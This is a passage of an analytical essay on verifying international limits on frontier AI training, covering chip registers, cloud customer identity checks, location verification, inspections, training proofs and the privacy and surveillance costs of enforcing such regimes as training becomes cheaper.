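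The usual reply is that frontier AI, unlike a bomb made from glass and a battery, depends on chips that few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. As long as the most dangerous systems need thousands of these chips, regulators can monitor a short list of companies instead of the public.

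### Registers, identity checks and inspections

Most of the other checks depend on a chip register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would require each country to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Owners would need approval to move them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to register anything.

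Reporting thresholds apply to training runs rather than chips. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators still rely on the companies' own figures.

Developers can also rent chips, so some proposals would make cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, as banks do. The scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would use information that customers already give when they order computing power, and would not need access to their code or data. But a customer could split an order among several providers, who would have to pool their records to detect it, exposing more customers' information. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from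 the industry-backed Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that identity checks conflict with privacy rules.

Location checks could detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the chip's region, though not to a particular building. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

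Inspectors can then visit a site, count its chips and compare them with the register. Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether the chips are training AI. The software has been 95% accurate in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

The table uses Ansari's ratings of readiness, in which "near-term" means that a tool needs engineering but no fundamental research.

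| Check | Whose information it exposes | Who sees it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chip makers and owners | Regulator or treaty body | Near-term |
| Reports of large training runs | Developers | Regulator | Usable now |
| Identity checks | Large cloud customers and their key staff | Cloud company, sometimes the regulator | Near-term |
| Location checks | Chip owners | Whoever runs the servers | Near-term in software |
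| Inspections | Data centre operators, possibly their staff and customers | Inspectors, including foreign ones under a treaty | Usable now |
| Proofs about training | Developers, and people in the training data if the proof leaks | Inspectors | Needs research |

### Proving how a developer trained a model

An inspector who finds 50,000 chips in a declared building still has to learn what they have been doing. The developer will not want to hand over its model or its data, which may include personal information. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way around this:

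1. During training, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It also records a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs.
4. For each hash, the developer identifies the transcript that produced it. The two sides then securely check that retraining from the transcript would give the same result.
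5. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that a developer can't train on chips missing from the inspectors' list.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of them. That chance is about the same whether the company owns 50,000 chips or a million.

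Shavit designed the system so that developers would not have to disclose their models or data. It covers only specialised data centre chips. Enforcing rules on small-scale use would mean policing people's personal computers, which he rejects on ethical grounds. But he presented the design as a set of unsolved problems, and three years later Ansari still rated such proofs as needing research. Many existing chips also lack the necessary security features.

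More recent work tries to avoid depending on the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work on its own. One uses security features in the chips. Two use external devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips to record their network traffic or power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. These three could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's traffic. That traffic can include users' conversations, so the risk to privacy depends largely on whether the device keeps readable messages or only fingerprints of them.

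Cryptographers would like to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Proving an entire training run this way still takes too much computation to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies properties of the finished model. Once the developer can no longer alter the model, the auditor chooses test material and the developer proves how the model performs on it. For the operations the paper covered, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Frontier models are far larger. A proof about a finished model also doesn't establish how much compute went into it, so this method alone could not show that a developer had respected a limit on training.

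### How many sites a regime would watch

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on H100s running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Each chip performs about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Dividing a training limit by that total gives the number of chips needed to reach it. The power figures assume 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips.

| Limit on training operations | Where it appears | H100s needed | Power | Data centres at least that large |
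|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft treaty | 230 | 0.23 MW | At most 30,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties in the EU | 2,300 | 2.3 MW | Fewer than 30,000 |
| 10²⁶ | California's vetoed SB 1047 | 23,000 | 23 MW | At most 1,325 |
| 10²⁷ | Bans in two 2025 proposals | 230,000 | 230 MW | Far fewer than 1,325 |

The last column uses 2023 estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten: 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimates include many sites with few AI chips, but they probably omit some private and Chinese sites and predate much of the AI building boom. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so a developer would need fewer of them.

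Enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations would require far less surveillance than Bostrom's worldwide system. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Inspectors would watch at most one site for every 600,000 of those users, and they would not need to know any user's name.

The regime would need a safety margin, though, because a developer could train more slowly or spread the work across several smaller sites. A tenfold margin would cover sites of 2.3 megawatts, which are much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably identify data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier found every such site in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

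Electricity records don't single out small AI clusters, because a cluster of 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. An agency that searched for small clusters this way would mostly examine organisations that had nothing to do with AI. Some large clusters could be hidden too. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for, excluding those whose owners could be identified with further work.

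### Why the net would widen

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 23,000 H100s today would need about 290 in four years and 11 in seven, which is fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without registering. Faster chips or a single large breakthrough would shorten the time.

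Widely distributed computing would have a similar effect. Checks on large customers don't affect small ones, but *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that this advantage weakens if people can combine chips through decentralised platforms.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. A regime that can stop a company from training its next model still can't find every copy of an existing one. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and released many of them openly. The draft treaty lets people keep using these models and bans only further training above 10²³ operations. By the treaty's own figures, 16 unregistered H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, so inspectors could easily miss a patient violator.

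Governments could slow the widening by restricting the research that makes training cheaper, as the draft treaty also proposes. But counting chips would not be enough to enforce such a restriction, so inspectors would have to watch people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two well-known models with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power.

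Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' work devices. He estimates that these would apply to thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. Another measure, automated filters that scan prompts and answers for forbidden research, would affect almost every user of AI. If a filter wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each week, it would flag 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Many AI companies already scan conversations for misuse, but under a treaty they would also have to prove to outside inspectors that they were scanning everything.

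Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such measures for political repression. Scher and colleagues argue that the race itself is the greater authoritarian danger, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a reason to accept some monitoring, but it doesn't make it safe. Officials who learn to scan every conversation for AI research could also scan for plans to protest.

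The surveillance objection is therefore weak against a limit on very large training runs but strong against a long ban that includes research. A limit on compute intrudes least at first, while dangerous training still needs a large site. As training gets cheaper, enforcing the limit will require either more intrusion or a higher tolerance for cheating.

### Safeguards on the regime itself

A narrow scope is the most common safeguard in published proposals. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to the use of thousands of chips for months, and the draft treaty leaves training below 10²² operations unsupervised. But neither limit would stop a government from using the records for something else. A purpose limitation could, for example, forbid officials from using a cloud customer's identity check in a tax or immigration case. Without one, agencies could match chip records for new purposes,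 as they did with American welfare and Social Security files.

Scher's work on research restrictions suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The draft treaty leaves this decision to politicians on an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council must agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Either country could therefore veto a search the other wants, but the veto gives little protection to a laboratory that both want to search.

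The draft treaty's detailed confidentiality rules protect trade secrets from competitors better than they protect people from the US and Chinese governments. Inspectors would see all the data for any training run above 10²² operations, and that data could include health records. They would work under supervision, with their access logged, and could not take data away. But the treaty's articles on training and inspections set no deadline for deleting what the treaty body keeps, and the body must pass all the information it receives to the United States and China.

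Independent audit is less developed. Baker and colleagues want several parties to vet the monitoring devices and approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could misuse them. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers and calls for a review conference every three years. However, only states can use its dispute procedure, so a researcher wrongly searched by inspectors would have to rely on national courts or on a government willing to complain. An auditor with access to the inspectors' logs and a duty to publish findings could discover abuses that neither government wanted to report.

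The draft treaty sets expiry dates only for emergency changes. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits on computing or research immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The halt would last until AI development was safe, potentially for decades. A shorter term with a public vote on renewal would force governments to justify the monitoring again, but only if it stopped when the term ended, unlike American collection under Section 702.
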